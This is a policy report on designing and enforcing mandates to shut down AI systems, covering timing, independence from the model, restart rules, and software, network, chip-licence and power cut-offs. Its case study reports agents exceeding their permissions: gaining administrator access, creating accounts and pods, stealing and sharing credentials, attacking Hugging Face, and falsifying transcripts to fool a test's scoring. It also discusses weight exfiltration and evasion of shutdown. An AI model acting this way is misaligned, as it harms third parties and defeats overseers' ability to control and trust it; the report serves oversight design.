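Suppose the regulator's main concern at the invented site is that the model will copy its own weights to an outside machine. The weights fill one terabyte, and the site limits outgoing traffic from those racks to one gigabit a second, so the copy would take about 133 minutes. If staff need an hour to notice and officials need 45 minutes to issue an order, 28 minutes remain to shut down the racks. A 15-minute shutdown limit would leave some margin. If the racks could instead send ten gigabits a second, the copy would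 finish in about 13 minutes, too soon for a shutdown order to arrive.

Marszal makes the same point about a chemical reactor whose cooling pump fails. Several minutes may pass before the temperature is high enough to trigger the safety system, and those minutes aren't available for the system's response. Marszal also wants engineers to divide the remaining time among the components, for example one second for the sensor, one for the controller and eight for the valve, so that the valve's supplier knows how fast it must close. At the invented site, the operator might allow three minutes to authenticate the order, two for staff to approve the shutdown, two to disable failover, five to save evidence and end the jobs, and three to cut off anything still running. The regulator mainly needs the 15-minute total, but the breakdown would show which step was slow when a test failed.

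### Completeness and persistence

Completeness is the share of covered computing that stops. At the invented site, a 99% requirement would let four of the 480 replicas keep running. A training run halts if enough of its chips stop, but for inference the only safe requirement is 100% of replicas. The calculation also needs a full list of covered machines, or an operator could report 100% while unlisted machines kept running.

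Persistence is how long the computing stays stopped. IEC 61511 requires a plant to remain in its safe state until someone initiates a reset, unless the specification provides otherwise. Marszal explains why with a furnace that shuts down because its fuel pressure is too high. Once the valves close, the pressure beyond them may fall, and a system that responded only to pressure would open them again. Failover software could similarly restart the computing in a data centre, since it would detect 480 missing replicas and try to replace them. The requirement should therefore prohibit any restart without a written release, even if a machine reboots or a new shift of staff arrives.

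### Independence

A shutdown mechanism should work without the cooperation of the AI system or of any single employee. IEC 61511 applies a version of this idea by requiring a manual means of shutdown, such as an emergency stop button, that bypasses the computer that normally decides when to trip the system. If a developer uses its model to help maintain the scheduler, a shutdown command that runs through the scheduler fails the requirement to work without the model's cooperation, because the model may be able to change the scheduler. The model should have no account, password or editing rights anywhere on the command path.

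The shutdown mechanism must be easy for staff to use in an emergency but hard to use by mistake or out of malice. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a set of recommendations for a single large project to build advanced AI, would let any worried staff member trigger an initial halt but require more senior approval for longer pauses. That suits a company's own precautions, but a false official order could shut down a service with millions of users. Requiring two people to approve the shutdown protects against one rogue employee. At least three trained people must be reachable at every hour so that one absence can't block it.

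### Conditions for restart

Nuclear regulation provides a strict model. Under eCFR's *Technical specifications*, part of the US federal regulations, a reactor that exceeds a safety limit must shut down. The operator must then notify the regulator, review the cause and record what it has done to prevent a recurrence, and it can't resume until the regulator authorises it. In *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, technical staff similarly present a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is tolerable) before training resumes, but they present it to the project's own board, which has an interest in restarting.

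Giving the decision to the regulator also carries a risk. Marszal recounts an ice storm in Ohio that froze a plant's manual resets. A restart rule could fail similarly if only one official could lift an order and nobody could reach that official. The clause should name a deputy and set a deadline for a decision, though a missed deadline shouldn't count as approval.

### Prescribing a mechanism or a result

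A legislator could require a mechanism ("install a remotely controlled circuit breaker on every power feed") or a result ("stop all covered computing within 15 minutes"). Mechanisms are easier to inspect, and a small operator may prefer a rule that tells it what to buy. But an operator can install the required equipment and still be unable to stop the computing. PHMSA noted that in the Enbridge spill at Marshall, Michigan, the pipeline's valves were useless until the operator realised that the pipeline had burst.

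PHMSA wrote its time limit as a required result. It set a single limit for every kind of valve, because different limits would have made enforcement difficult, and it let operators propose alternative technologies. Honeywell's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511* (2017) lists flexibility among the benefits of rules that specify results, but warns that they take more effort to implement and leave the user to decide how much risk to tolerate. A shutdown mandate can avoid the second problem by fixing the limits in the rule and letting the operator choose only the method.

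The more serious weakness is that companies may design for the test. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* gives the example of Volkswagen, which evaded American limits on nitrogen oxide emissions for seven years. A company can also design for the test without cheating. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015) describes a crash test that used only dummies the size of an average man, so airbags deployed at speeds meant for a man of that size. If every shutdown test took place on a weekday with the scheduler working, operators would probably build a system that worked under those conditions but might fail under others.

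A mix of required results and prescribed mechanisms seems best. Tests can measure time, completeness and persistence, so the law can state those as required results. Independence is harder to measure because nobody can safely stage a realistic test against a capable model that is trying to resist, so the law should prescribe some mechanisms for it, such as a manual cut-off that bypasses the scheduler.

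### One full stop or several steps

*Beyond Training* (2026), which assesses ways to govern models in use, describes four steps of increasing severity: limiting how fast customers can use a model, suspending a customer, withdrawing a version of the model and closing the whole platform. It finds that four vendors offer parts of this approach. According to the paper, the approach is ready for use against customers who misuse a model, but weaker against people who retrain one for their own purposes.

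Graduated steps limit the damage from a mistaken or excessive order. They also make officials more likely to act early, since officials whose only option is to shut down a major service may wait until they are certain. Feldgoise and colleagues add that different incidents need different responses. Blocking an account may deal with a malicious user, while an agent that has escaped unnoticed may require several broader measures at once.

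A full stop doesn't depend on a correct diagnosis, which matters early in an emergency, when the cause may be unknown. It is also easier to verify than throttling, although a mandate could make throttling checkable by setting a fixed ceiling, such as two million tokens (short pieces of text) a minute, instead of a share of the normal rate. Electricity readings would be a poor check on that ceiling because a chip's power use doesn't fall in proportion to its output. *Battery-Assisted Operation of Hyperscale AI Data Centers under Connect-and-Manage Interconnection Practices* (2026) models the relationship as a curve.

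A mandate could let the regulator order a lesser step but require a full stop if the operator can't confirm within, for example, five minutes that it has taken that step. An operator that hadn't built the means to take lesser steps would then have to stop fully, which is more expensive.

### Preserving the evidence

Saving the model weights, the logs and any unfinished agent tasks takes time, which conflicts with the duty to stop quickly. The conflict is sharpest in training, where the software saves its progress only at periodic checkpoints. *Battery-Assisted Operation*, which is about managing a site's electricity demand, allows a shutdown only at a checkpoint so that no work is lost. That is sensible for saving power but unacceptable in an emergency. If the invented site saved its progress every hour, an operator that waited for the next checkpoint could miss the 15-minute limit by 45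 minutes.

Stopping the training run without waiting for a save would cost little. The run uses 20,160 chips, so losing a full hour of work at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $40,000. Investigators would also lose the most recent version of the weights, which might matter if the model's behaviour had just changed. The clause should therefore allow an emergency save within the time limit but require the operator to stop on time even if the save is incomplete.

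Logs are easier to protect if the site copies them continuously to storage that the model can't alter. The operator could encrypt the saved weights and split the key with the regulator, so that neither could restart the model without the other. Queued tasks should be kept frozen rather than deleted.

### Critical services

Some customers can't safely lose a model without warning. A hospital may use one to summarise patient records in its emergency department, and A-Team Insight notes that trading, settlement and risk systems may run on the same infrastructure. Legislators will be tempted to exempt such services.

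A loosely written exemption could let a developer avoid shutting anything down. Suppose the clause exempted "systems that serve hospitals" and one of the invented developer's thousands of customers was a hospital group. The software that distributes requests would normally spread the hospitals' traffic across all 480 replicas, without any planning by the developer. Every replica would then serve hospitals, and the developer could claim that none of them had to stop. An exempt replica would also be a full copy of the dangerous model, open to anyone who had stolen a hospital's password.

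PHMSA's valve rule has a narrower exemption. According to the Alabama Public Service Commission's summary, an operator may leave a valve open after a rupture only if it has notified PHMSA, worked out procedures with the emergency services and obtained their agreement. An AI rule could similarly require the operator to name each exempt service in advance, run it on separate racks and get the regulator's approval.

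A better solution is to keep an older or smaller model ready for the hospitals, which would make the exemption unnecessary. That arrangement also needs checking across companies, because two AI companies could each name the other as its hospitals' backup, and simultaneous shutdown orders would then leave the hospitals without a model. IEC 61511 similarly requires designers to identify individually safe states that become dangerous when they occur together, such as several vessels releasing gas into one flare at the same time.

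### A vague clause rewritten

The vague version for the invented site might read: "The developer shall maintain a technical capability to shut down its AI systems." The developer has a script that tells the scheduler to end every replica. On a Tuesday afternoon, its lead engineer runs it for an inspector, and all 480 replicas stop within four minutes, so the inspector has no grounds to fail the site under this clause.

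Suppose a real order arrives at 2:00 on a Saturday morning. It goes to the registered contact, which is the engineer's phone, and the engineer sees it at 2:31. The last replica stops at 2:47. The shutdown script was written before the training run began, so it misses 280 racks, which keep running. At 3:05 the scheduler, which treats the missing replicas as a fault, restarts 60 of them. The table compares these events with a precise clause, whose figures are also illustrative.

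| Quantity | Precise requirement | What happens on Saturday |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The model, its derivatives and all related training, on all 760 racks; new racks join on their first day of use | The script covers 480 racks |
| Time to stop | 15 minutes from the order's arrival | 47 minutes for the replicas; training never stops |
| Completeness | Every replica and training job, with weights cleared from the chips | 63% of covered racks stop |
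| Persistence | No restart without written release | 60 replicas return after 18 minutes |
| Independence | No model access to the command path; any two of six trained staff can act, with three reachable at all times; a manual cut-off bypasses the scheduler | One engineer can act; the model helps maintain the scheduler |
| Restart | Written cause and remedy; regulator decides within five days; ten replicas run for 24 hours before the rest | No procedure exists |
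| Evidence | Logs leave the machine within one minute; encrypted copy of the weights | Logs disappear when the jobs end |
| Critical services | Hospitals switch within five minutes to an older model on four racks outside the 760 | The hospitals lose their service |

The developer could fix several of these failures within weeks by setting up a staff rota, updating the script and changing the scheduler's settings. Independence would take longer, because the developer would have to remove the model's access to software it helps maintain and build a way to stop the racks without using the scheduler.

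## Stopping the workload by software, network or chip

An operator can stop AI computing without cutting the electricity. It can close an account, refuse requests to a model, end the jobs, disconnect the machines from the network or disable the chips. Feldgoise and colleagues sort measures like these by "intervention level", meaning roughly the layer of technology at which someone steps in. The levels range from the hardware and buildings that support an AI system to the software and communications through which it acts.

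How much a measure stops depends on its breadth as well as its level. At the network level, an operator can block one internet address or cut the connections among many. At the infrastructure level, it can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre. A shutdown order therefore has to specify both breadth and level. The measures below are listed from those that usually stop the least to those that usually stop the most.

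### Closing accounts and revoking credentials

A developer can block a malicious customer without affecting others by suspending the account, so that its service refuses the customer's next request. A cloud provider can do the same to a tenant that rents its machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to practical use, and counts this kind of access control among those ready now. The main weakness of access control is that the customer can move to another provider, perhaps in another country.

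If the danger comes from an AI agent, the operator can revoke the passwords, keys and tokens (temporary digital passes) that let it use other services. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* recommends keeping the controls for revoking these credentials outside the agent's own software.

Revoking one credential can take seconds, but an agent may hold many, from several issuers. During the July 2026 incident, according to OpenAI, one agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials that belonged to other people and shared them with the other agents. OpenAI could not revoke these, because only a credential's issuer can do so. An agent that obtains a service's token-signing key can also make new tokens, as some of OpenAI's agents did on July 19. The operator then has to replace the signing key as well as revoke the tokens.

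Revoking a credential is a narrow measure only when workloads do not share it. OpenAI had given many of its research workloads the same credential for an internal store of software packages, so nobody could revoke it for one misbehaving agent without affecting the others.

A verifier can check the issuing service's log for the time of the revocation and for later attempts to use the credential. A refused attempt is better evidence than the recorded revocation time because it shows that the credential had stopped working.

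### Turning away requests to the model

A developer can cut off all of a model's users at once. *AI Kill Switch* (2026), a guide to shutting down models in production, describes three ways to do it. The gateway, the software that receives requests from users, can return a prepared reply instead of passing the request on. A setting in the application can direct all traffic to a version that works without AI. The load balancer, which distributes requests among the replicas, can drop the model from its list of destinations. According to the guide, a shutdown takes minutes and should require a single action rather than a 15-step procedure.

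All users lose access to the model, including those who depend on it. Preparing a standard "unavailable" message reduces the damage a little, because a hospital's software can recognise the message and switch to a backup, whereas an unexpected error might crash the software.

The guide describes the result as an immediate halt to all inference. That is too strong, because the developer's own staff and agents may reach the model by another route. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran inside OpenAI, mostly on a research model that had no outside customers, so closing OpenAI's public services would not have stopped them.

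At the hypothetical site from the previous section, closing the gateway would leave 480 replicas loaded and ready to resume work as soon as someone reopened it. The 280 training racks would keep running. An inspector could send a test request from outside, but a refusal would prove only that the gateway was closed.

This measure also depends on users reaching the model through the developer. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot cut off access. Rep. Ted Lieu acknowledges that the AI Kill Switch Act as written would not affect such models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

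### Ending the jobs

Whoever runs the scheduler can stop the workload by ending its programs. To prevent failover, the operator should first block new jobs and set the required number of replicas to zero, then end the running jobs. Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing programs on a cluster, by default gives a program 30 seconds to shut down before ending it by force. A well-prepared operator could therefore clear hundreds of racks in a few minutes without stopping other tenants' jobs.

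The operator also has to identify which jobs to stop. OpenAI is developing tools that will let its staff halt evaluations (tests of a model) by type of workload, type of agent or task. This suggests that in July its staff had no quick way to select everything they needed to stop.

Jobs that nobody authorised are harder to find. After the July incident, OpenAI's staff terminated six pods (the units in which Kubernetes runs programs) that the agents had created for themselves. Cancelling every job on the official list of evaluations would have left them running. An operator should therefore compare the scheduler's list with what each machine is running, using software that the AI system can't change.

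The scheduler records when each job started and ended, which makes this measure easy to document. But the company under investigation usually keeps those records, and an AI system with administrator access might alter them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that AI agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, all on a small scale. The agents were trying to fool the test's scoring system, but the transcripts would also have misled a regulator who relied on them.

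### Isolating the machines

An operator can cut the programs' network connections and leave them running. Firewalls can block particular addresses, routers can drop all traffic to a group of racks, and staff can unplug the cables as a last resort. The tenant, the cloud provider, the building operator and the telecommunications company each control some of these connections, so a regulator can choose which of them to order to act.

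Network isolation suits a case in which a thief is copying the model's weights out of the facility. If the operator of the hypothetical site cut the external connection an hour into the copying, the thief would have less than half of the file. Shutting down the replicas might not stop the copying, because the weights could be coming from a storage machine that isn't running the model.

The computing continues, though, because a training run needs no outside connection once its data is on the site, and an isolated replica remains loaded. Cutting the network between the racks as well would stop the training run but not the invented site's replicas, because each fits on a single rack.

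Cutting the network connections also blocks the stop command and the readings for the regulator if they travel over the same network as everything else. The operator needs a separate management network, or it has to end the jobs before it cuts the connections.

Isolation usually fails because another route remains open. OpenAI's plan since the incident includes closing alternative paths through shared services, cloud systems and private links. It puts one layer of network controls around each sandbox (an isolated virtual computer) and an independent layer around the cluster. Workloads are not supposed to be able to change either layer.

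Network isolation leaves unusually good evidence because the operator and the telecommunications company can each measure traffic on the connection between them. If both companies' equipment recorded traffic falling to zero at 14:05, the regulator doesn't have to rely on the operator's account alone.

### Licences that expire on the chip

All these measures depend on someone who controls the machines and is willing to act. A switch inside the chip could still work if the operator refused, or if thieves had taken the chip to an unknown location. A thief could block a shutdown command by keeping the chip offline or shielding it from signals. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes a "deadman's switch", which stops the chip unless it keeps receiving permission to run.

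Petrie's design puts thousands of small circuits called security blocks on each chip. Every block controls some simple operation that the chip can't do without, such as addition or passing data in the right direction. Each block works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, so its part of the chip doesn't work.
2. The block generates a random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the licensing authority, probably through the chip's owner.
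3. If the authority approves, it uses a secret key to sign a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer built into its circuits. If the licence is genuine, the block increases its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one.
6. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip, and the chip's calculations go wrong.

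The nonce prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. The public key can check licences but can't create them, so taking the chip apart reveals no secret. The number of blocks is a defence too, because an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie calculates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of an H100.

Long-lasting licences would slow a shutdown. Petrie suggests making them valid for days so that a broken connection doesn't shut down a site by accident, but a chip with a fresh licence could then run for days after a shutdown order. To meet the invented site's 15-minute limit, each of the developer's 54,720 chips would need a new licence at least every 15 minutes. The authority would have to issue over five million licences a day, and a 15-minute outage at its office would stop the whole site.

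The allowance in this design also counts operations rather than time, so a chip that sat idle for a month could still use what remained. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* mentions a licence that expires after a fixed clock time, which would prevent this. Such a licence could be delivered on a physical drive to chips without an internet connection.

Expiring licences seem more useful for keeping chips off than for stopping them quickly. A chip's allowance returns to zero whenever it loses power, so once an operator had ended the jobs and restarted the machines, neither failover software nor staff could run the model on those chips again until the authority issued new licences. The authority would also have its own record of every licence it had issued.

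But the licence applies to a chip rather than a model, so withholding it stops everything on that chip and doesn't affect a replica on unlicensed chips elsewhere. Petrie aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips to make a large secret training run very difficult, but a replica at the invented site needs only 72 chips.

### What is on sale and what is still research

Some of the components are already in shipped products. The H100 has secret keys fused into it at the factory, a secure boot process that accepts only signed firmware (the chip's built-in control software), and attestation, which lets it send an outsider a signed report about its state. CNAS (2024) cites related mechanisms in iPhones, where they block the installation of unauthorised applications, and in Google's data centres, where they let the company check remotely that nobody has compromised its chips. Intel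 sells Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features by licence.

According to *Mechanisms*, a firmware update might be able to add operating licences to today's AI chips. Petrie, who proposed a firmware version in earlier work, considers it the fastest option but warns that someone with physical access might defeat it at a single point. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also lists tamper protection as an open problem, particularly against states.

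Nobody sells an AI chip with Petrie's security blocks, and the circuits can't be added to chips already in data centres. Ansari places both built-in off-switches and remote disablement in the category "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Ansari estimates that developing such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to enter use. If work had started in April 2026, when the review appeared, the switches would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034.

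A milder proposal would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance instead of stopping it. That would prevent most large training runs but would not satisfy a requirement for a complete stop. At the invented site, the 480 replicas would still do as much work as about five running at full speed.

Even less ambitious controls have met resistance. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require a way to verify where advanced chips are, but not a way to disable them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's mandates "potentially infeasible", while Nvidia, a member, privately told one of the bill's sponsors that it could meet them. The dispute suggests that legislators shouldn't treat the industry's public statements as conclusive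 about what is technically possible. Nvidia's statement doesn't show that an off-switch is equally feasible, since Ansari rates location tracking as closer to use.

### The switch as a target

A common objection is that a switch able to stop a million chips would be very valuable to an attacker. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* calls it a "juicy target" for hackers. An attacker might want to shut down chips that should be running, or to block a required shutdown.

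Petrie considers three attacks on the licensing system. An attacker who stole the authority's secret keys could issue unlimited licences, which would make the switch useless. One who destroyed every copy of the keys would permanently disable the chips. One who blocked communication with the authority would stop the chips once their licences ran out.

Petrie proposes guarding against theft by requiring several independent parties to approve the use of a key, and by giving different batches of chips different keys so that one theft wouldn't unlock them all. Backups in several places protect against destruction. Long licences and alternative channels, such as satellites or couriers with storage drives, protect against a blocked network.

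Each of these defences works well against a particular attack, but they conflict with each other. Every backup of a key is another copy to steal. If several parties must approve each licence, a single hacked or unreachable party may stop chips that should be running. Long licences delay a real shutdown. A regulator would have to decide which failure to treat as most serious, and the answer might differ between a site that serves hospitals and one that only trains models.

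The political objection is harder to answer with engineering. Castro (2024) argues in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI* that they would raise the cost of American chips and make customers worry that the US government could unilaterally shut down their computing. Ansari agrees that the main obstacle to remote disablement is political, because many states would not accept another state's control over their chips.

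*FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes chip controls that anyone could inspect and that would operate under rules agreed on by several countries. If built, they would answer Castro, since no government could act alone. Ansari finds that schemes for sharing this authority among countries exist only in outline.

### Matching the cut-off to the incident

Because of these differences, Feldgoise and colleagues advise matching the cut-off to the incident. Blocking an internet address, restricting access to the model, disabling the software that connects the model to its tools or disconnecting a chip could each stop a malicious customer of a commercial service. In that case, the developer knows where the model is running and can choose the measure that disrupts the fewest people. With an escaped agent, organisations that control different measures may have to coordinate.

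Before issuing an order, officials would have to find out where the incident is coming from, which measure would halt it with the least disruption, and how to reach whoever controls it. The table compares these measures. Its times are rough estimates for a prepared operator, counted from the decision to act.

| Measure | Level | Who can act | Time | What else stops | Evidence for a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
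| Suspend an account or revoke a credential | Software | Developer, cloud provider or issuer of the credential | Seconds to minutes | Other work that uses the same account or credential | Log of refused attempts |
| Turn away requests | Software | Developer, or a cloud provider that serves the model | Minutes | All customers' use of the model | Refused test requests |
| End the jobs | Software | Whoever runs the scheduler | Minutes | Unsaved work in those jobs | Job records, checked against the machines |
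| Isolate the machines | Network | Tenant, cloud provider, building operator or telecommunications company | Minutes | Other services on those machines | Traffic readings from both ends |
| Withhold chip licences (proposed) | Infrastructure | Licensing authority | Up to the life of the licence | Everything on those chips | The authority's record of licences |

### How OpenAI and Hugging Face stopped the July 2026 agents

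OpenAI had a chance to act three weeks before its main response. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, and staff traced it to agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

On July 5, after the agents' heavy use had crashed the internal package store, staff found that the agents had gained administrator access to it. They took the store offline that day and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI also paused some evaluations, according to METR, but resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. By July 8, agents had reached the internet again. OpenAI says the leaders of the response did not know that the agents had been using the store to communicate with each other. They had treated the incident as a break-in to one service and limited the cut-off to that service.

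The attack on Hugging Face began on July 11. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, including those coordinating the attack. METR could not establish why, but thinks an external process probably killed them. The stoppage was probably not a deliberate response to the attack, because OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack until July 20.

Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. It revoked the stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and contacted Modal, a cloud company, to have the agents removed from a customer's system they were using as a base. METR's transcripts show that one agent told the others its Hugging Face credential was now invalid, while another assumed the refusal was a temporary fault and decided to wait.

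Hugging Face had protected its own systems, but it could not stop the agents at their source because it didn't know whose they were. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, states that the company had not identified the model behind the attack. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's main response began with another alert, at 12:03 UTC on Sunday, July 19. Staff started stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and created a new administrator account, which staff deleted at 00:55 on July 20. OpenAI's timeline does not separate the time staff spent working out what was happening from the time they spent deciding what to do.

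On July 20, OpenAI used most of the software and network measures described above. Staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, blocked ExploitGym from starting again and, at first, denied research workloads all outgoing network access. OpenAI also asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials OpenAI had found in the agents' files. Hugging Face had already revoked them, and Willison writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI realised the two companies were investigating the same incident.

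Stopping every copy of the model took longer. By July 23, staff had reported that all workloads using that family of research models were shut down, and OpenAI had locked away the weights. But OpenAI says all training and inference related to the main model ended on July 25, which suggests that the earlier report was incomplete. On July 29, ten days after the alert, it found and shut down another version from the same family that had been receiving little traffic. The process took this long even though OpenAI wanted to stop its own model and had full access to its machines. A regulator who had accepted the July 23 report as proof would have wrongly believed for six days that the shutdown was complete.

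The incident is weak evidence about a model that tries to avoid being stopped. The agents hid some of their actions, but their goal was to pass a test, and METR describes no attempt to keep running after the lockout. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

On June 27 the staff on call needed a reason to stop the test. OpenAI has since changed this, and staff are now expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert from the company's monitoring software is a false alarm. OpenAI is also building a system to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the alert.

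## Cutting the electricity

Software and network measures work only if some of the site's equipment still responds to commands. Cutting the power avoids this weakness, because a chip can't run any program without electricity. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector* argues for using energy infrastructure as an extra layer of protection, and describes it as most relevant where dangerous AI depends on large, visible sites. But engineers design those sites to keep running when the electricity fails.

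### From the substation to the chip

A large site usually takes electricity from the transmission grid at more than 100,000 volts. Transformers in a substation lower the voltage before the current reaches the switchgear, a bank of large circuit breakers. At each building, a transfer switch connects the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) and its batteries to either the grid or the building's generators. Distribution units carry the current from the UPS to the racks, most of which have two separate feeds so the servers keep running if one fails.

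| Where the cut happens | Who usually controls it | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Breaker at the substation | Electricity utility | Everything with backup power |
| Site's main switchgear | Building operator | Everything with backup power |
| Generators and transfer switch | Building operator | Everything, while the grid is connected |
| UPS output | Building operator | Only racks with another feed or their own batteries |
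| Distribution unit | Building operator | Racks on other circuits or with a second feed |
| Power supply in the rack | Whoever runs the servers | All other racks |

A government could have the utility open the substation breaker without the building operator's help, but nearly all the computing would continue while backup power lasted. The breakers that would stop it are inside the building. To make a power cut effective, a regulator therefore needs a legal duty on the building operator, which the AI Kill Switch Act doesn't create.

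### Emergency power-off buttons

Many computer halls have an emergency power-off button, which opens the breakers on every supply to the room, including the batteries, and usually stops the ventilation. It is mainly meant to protect firefighters from electric shock and to keep the equipment from feeding a fire.

In the United States, the requirement comes mostly from Article 645 of the National Electrical Code, a model code that states and cities adopt into law. Article 645 requires labelled controls that staff and firefighters can reach during a fire and that cut power to both the computers and the room's ventilation. NFPA 75, a fire-protection standard for computer rooms, has a similar provision.

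A designer can avoid the button, however. Article 645 is optional and allows more flexible wiring in return for extra precautions, so a designer who follows the code's ordinary wiring rules doesn't have to install the button. The article also exempts some critical facilities if they have an approved procedure for cutting the power, qualified staff always on hand, and suitable fire detection and suppression. Many operators choose one of these options because an accidental press can stop an entire hall. Others keep the button but put it under a cover or add an alarm that sounds before it can be pressed.

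Where a room has an emergency power-off button, it's the closest thing to a ready-made kill switch. It works in seconds, doesn't depend on the scheduler and keeps the room off until someone resets it. But someone has to be there to press it, and it stops every tenant's machines in the room. Shutting down a whole site may take several presses, since each hall normally has its own button.

### What happens when the grid connection opens

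The invented site from earlier has 800 racks and uses 100 megawatts for computing. In this example, cooling and other equipment use another 25 megawatts. The batteries can power the racks for five minutes, and the generators can power the whole site for 48 hours before running out of diesel. The utility opens its breaker at 15:00 on a Monday.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 15:00:00 | The batteries take over without a gap, and the racks keep computing |
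| 15:00:10 | The generators reach working speed |
| 15:01 | The generators are carrying the racks, and the chillers are restarting |
| 15:05 | The batteries would now be empty if the generators had failed to start |
| 17:13 | A thief who began copying the model's weights at 15:00 finishes |
| Wednesday 15:00 | The diesel runs out, unless lorries have brought more |

The 48-hour supply would be about 1.6 million litres of diesel. An operator could make it last 80 hours by running only the 480 replicas of the developer's main model, with a matching share of the cooling, which would draw 75 megawatts. Waiting for the tanks to empty is therefore not a workable way to stop an AI system.

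Some operators provide less backup power for training than for inference, because a training run can resume from its last saved state. At such a site, a grid cut could stop the 280 racks training the new model and leave all 480 replicas of the old model running.

Backup power is also plentiful. According to E&E News' *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators*, US Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the country has 35 gigawatts of idle backup generators. That is more than forty times the computing load at Abilene.

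Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Three incidents in Northern Virginia fit that description to some degree. In July 2024, equipment failed on a transmission line and 60 data centres drawing 1,500 megawatts switched to their generators at once, according to Quartz (2026). In the summer of 2025, a fire disabled a substation in Loudoun County, and the data centres it served ran on backup power for several days, as Gottlieb reports in *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*. On July 22, 2026, 3.8 gigawatts of demand dropped off the regional grid. Howland (2026), in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*, calls this the largest such event in the history of PJM, the grid's operator.

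The substation fire most closely resembles an ordered grid cut, because the sites lost their supply and kept running for days. In 2024 and 2026, the data centres' own equipment switched them to backup when it detected a disturbance, so those incidents mainly show how quickly the changeover happens.

### An interlock that would stop the computing

Cutting grid power would stop the computing only if the same signal that opened the grid breaker also disconnected the batteries and kept the generators from starting. This linked control, called an interlock, would work, but it would also shut off the cooling, the security cameras and any instruments the regulator relied on.

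Opening the breakers between the UPS and the racks would be better, because electricity from the grid, the batteries and the generators all passes through them. The cooling and cameras could stay on. At the invented site, the operator could cut both feeds to each of the developer's 760 racks and leave the other customers' 40 racks running, if the two groups were on separate circuits. Some newer racks have their own batteries and would run for a few more minutes, so the 15-minute limit would have to allow for that.

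This arrangement could also meet the requirements for persistence and independence. Electrical engineers already use lockout relays, which hold a breaker open until someone resets the relay by hand. If the relay's wiring had no connection to the computer network, neither failover software nor an AI system could close the breakers again.

These parts are all ordinary, but operators reasonably object that any device that can cut the power can also cut it by mistake, and their customers pay for continuous service. Requiring two people to turn separate keys would reduce that risk but delay a shutdown by perhaps a minute.

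### Sites with their own power plants

At some sites, opening the grid breaker would do little because the site generates its own electricity. Colossus, the complex xAI built to train its Grok models, has had as many as 35 gas turbines, according to a description in the AI Incident Database. In *Dark Gigawatts*, Occam Edge counts more than ten gigawatts of on-site generation at twelve AI projects, although this includes equipment that companies have only announced or ordered.

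Public documents don't show how much of this generation is running. Companies don't publish records of new turbines entering service, and according to Occam Edge, some of the fastest-growing sites rent temporary turbines without disclosing them. A regulator who relied on public information could order a utility to disconnect a site without knowing that the site had a second power supply.

Somebody outside the site could cut off the gas, but stored diesel or batteries might keep the computers running. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports doubts about the reliability of off-grid sites. Builders may respond by adding spare turbines and batteries, and a shutdown order would then have to cover even more equipment. Breakers next to the racks avoid this problem because they work the same way whatever the power source.

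### The Brown University study of a power cut

In a white paper published by Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab in October 2026, Colgan and colleagues examine whether US officials could lawfully use a power cut against an AI system. They rank six responses in order of escalation and put disconnection from the grid last because it's the least precise and most costly.

| Rung | Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
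|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system | Developer or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Disconnect it voluntarily or revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The agent has credentials that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
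| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached or has lost control of its systems |
| 5 | Compel others to disconnect the network | Network companies and building operators | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| 6 | Disconnect the facility from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

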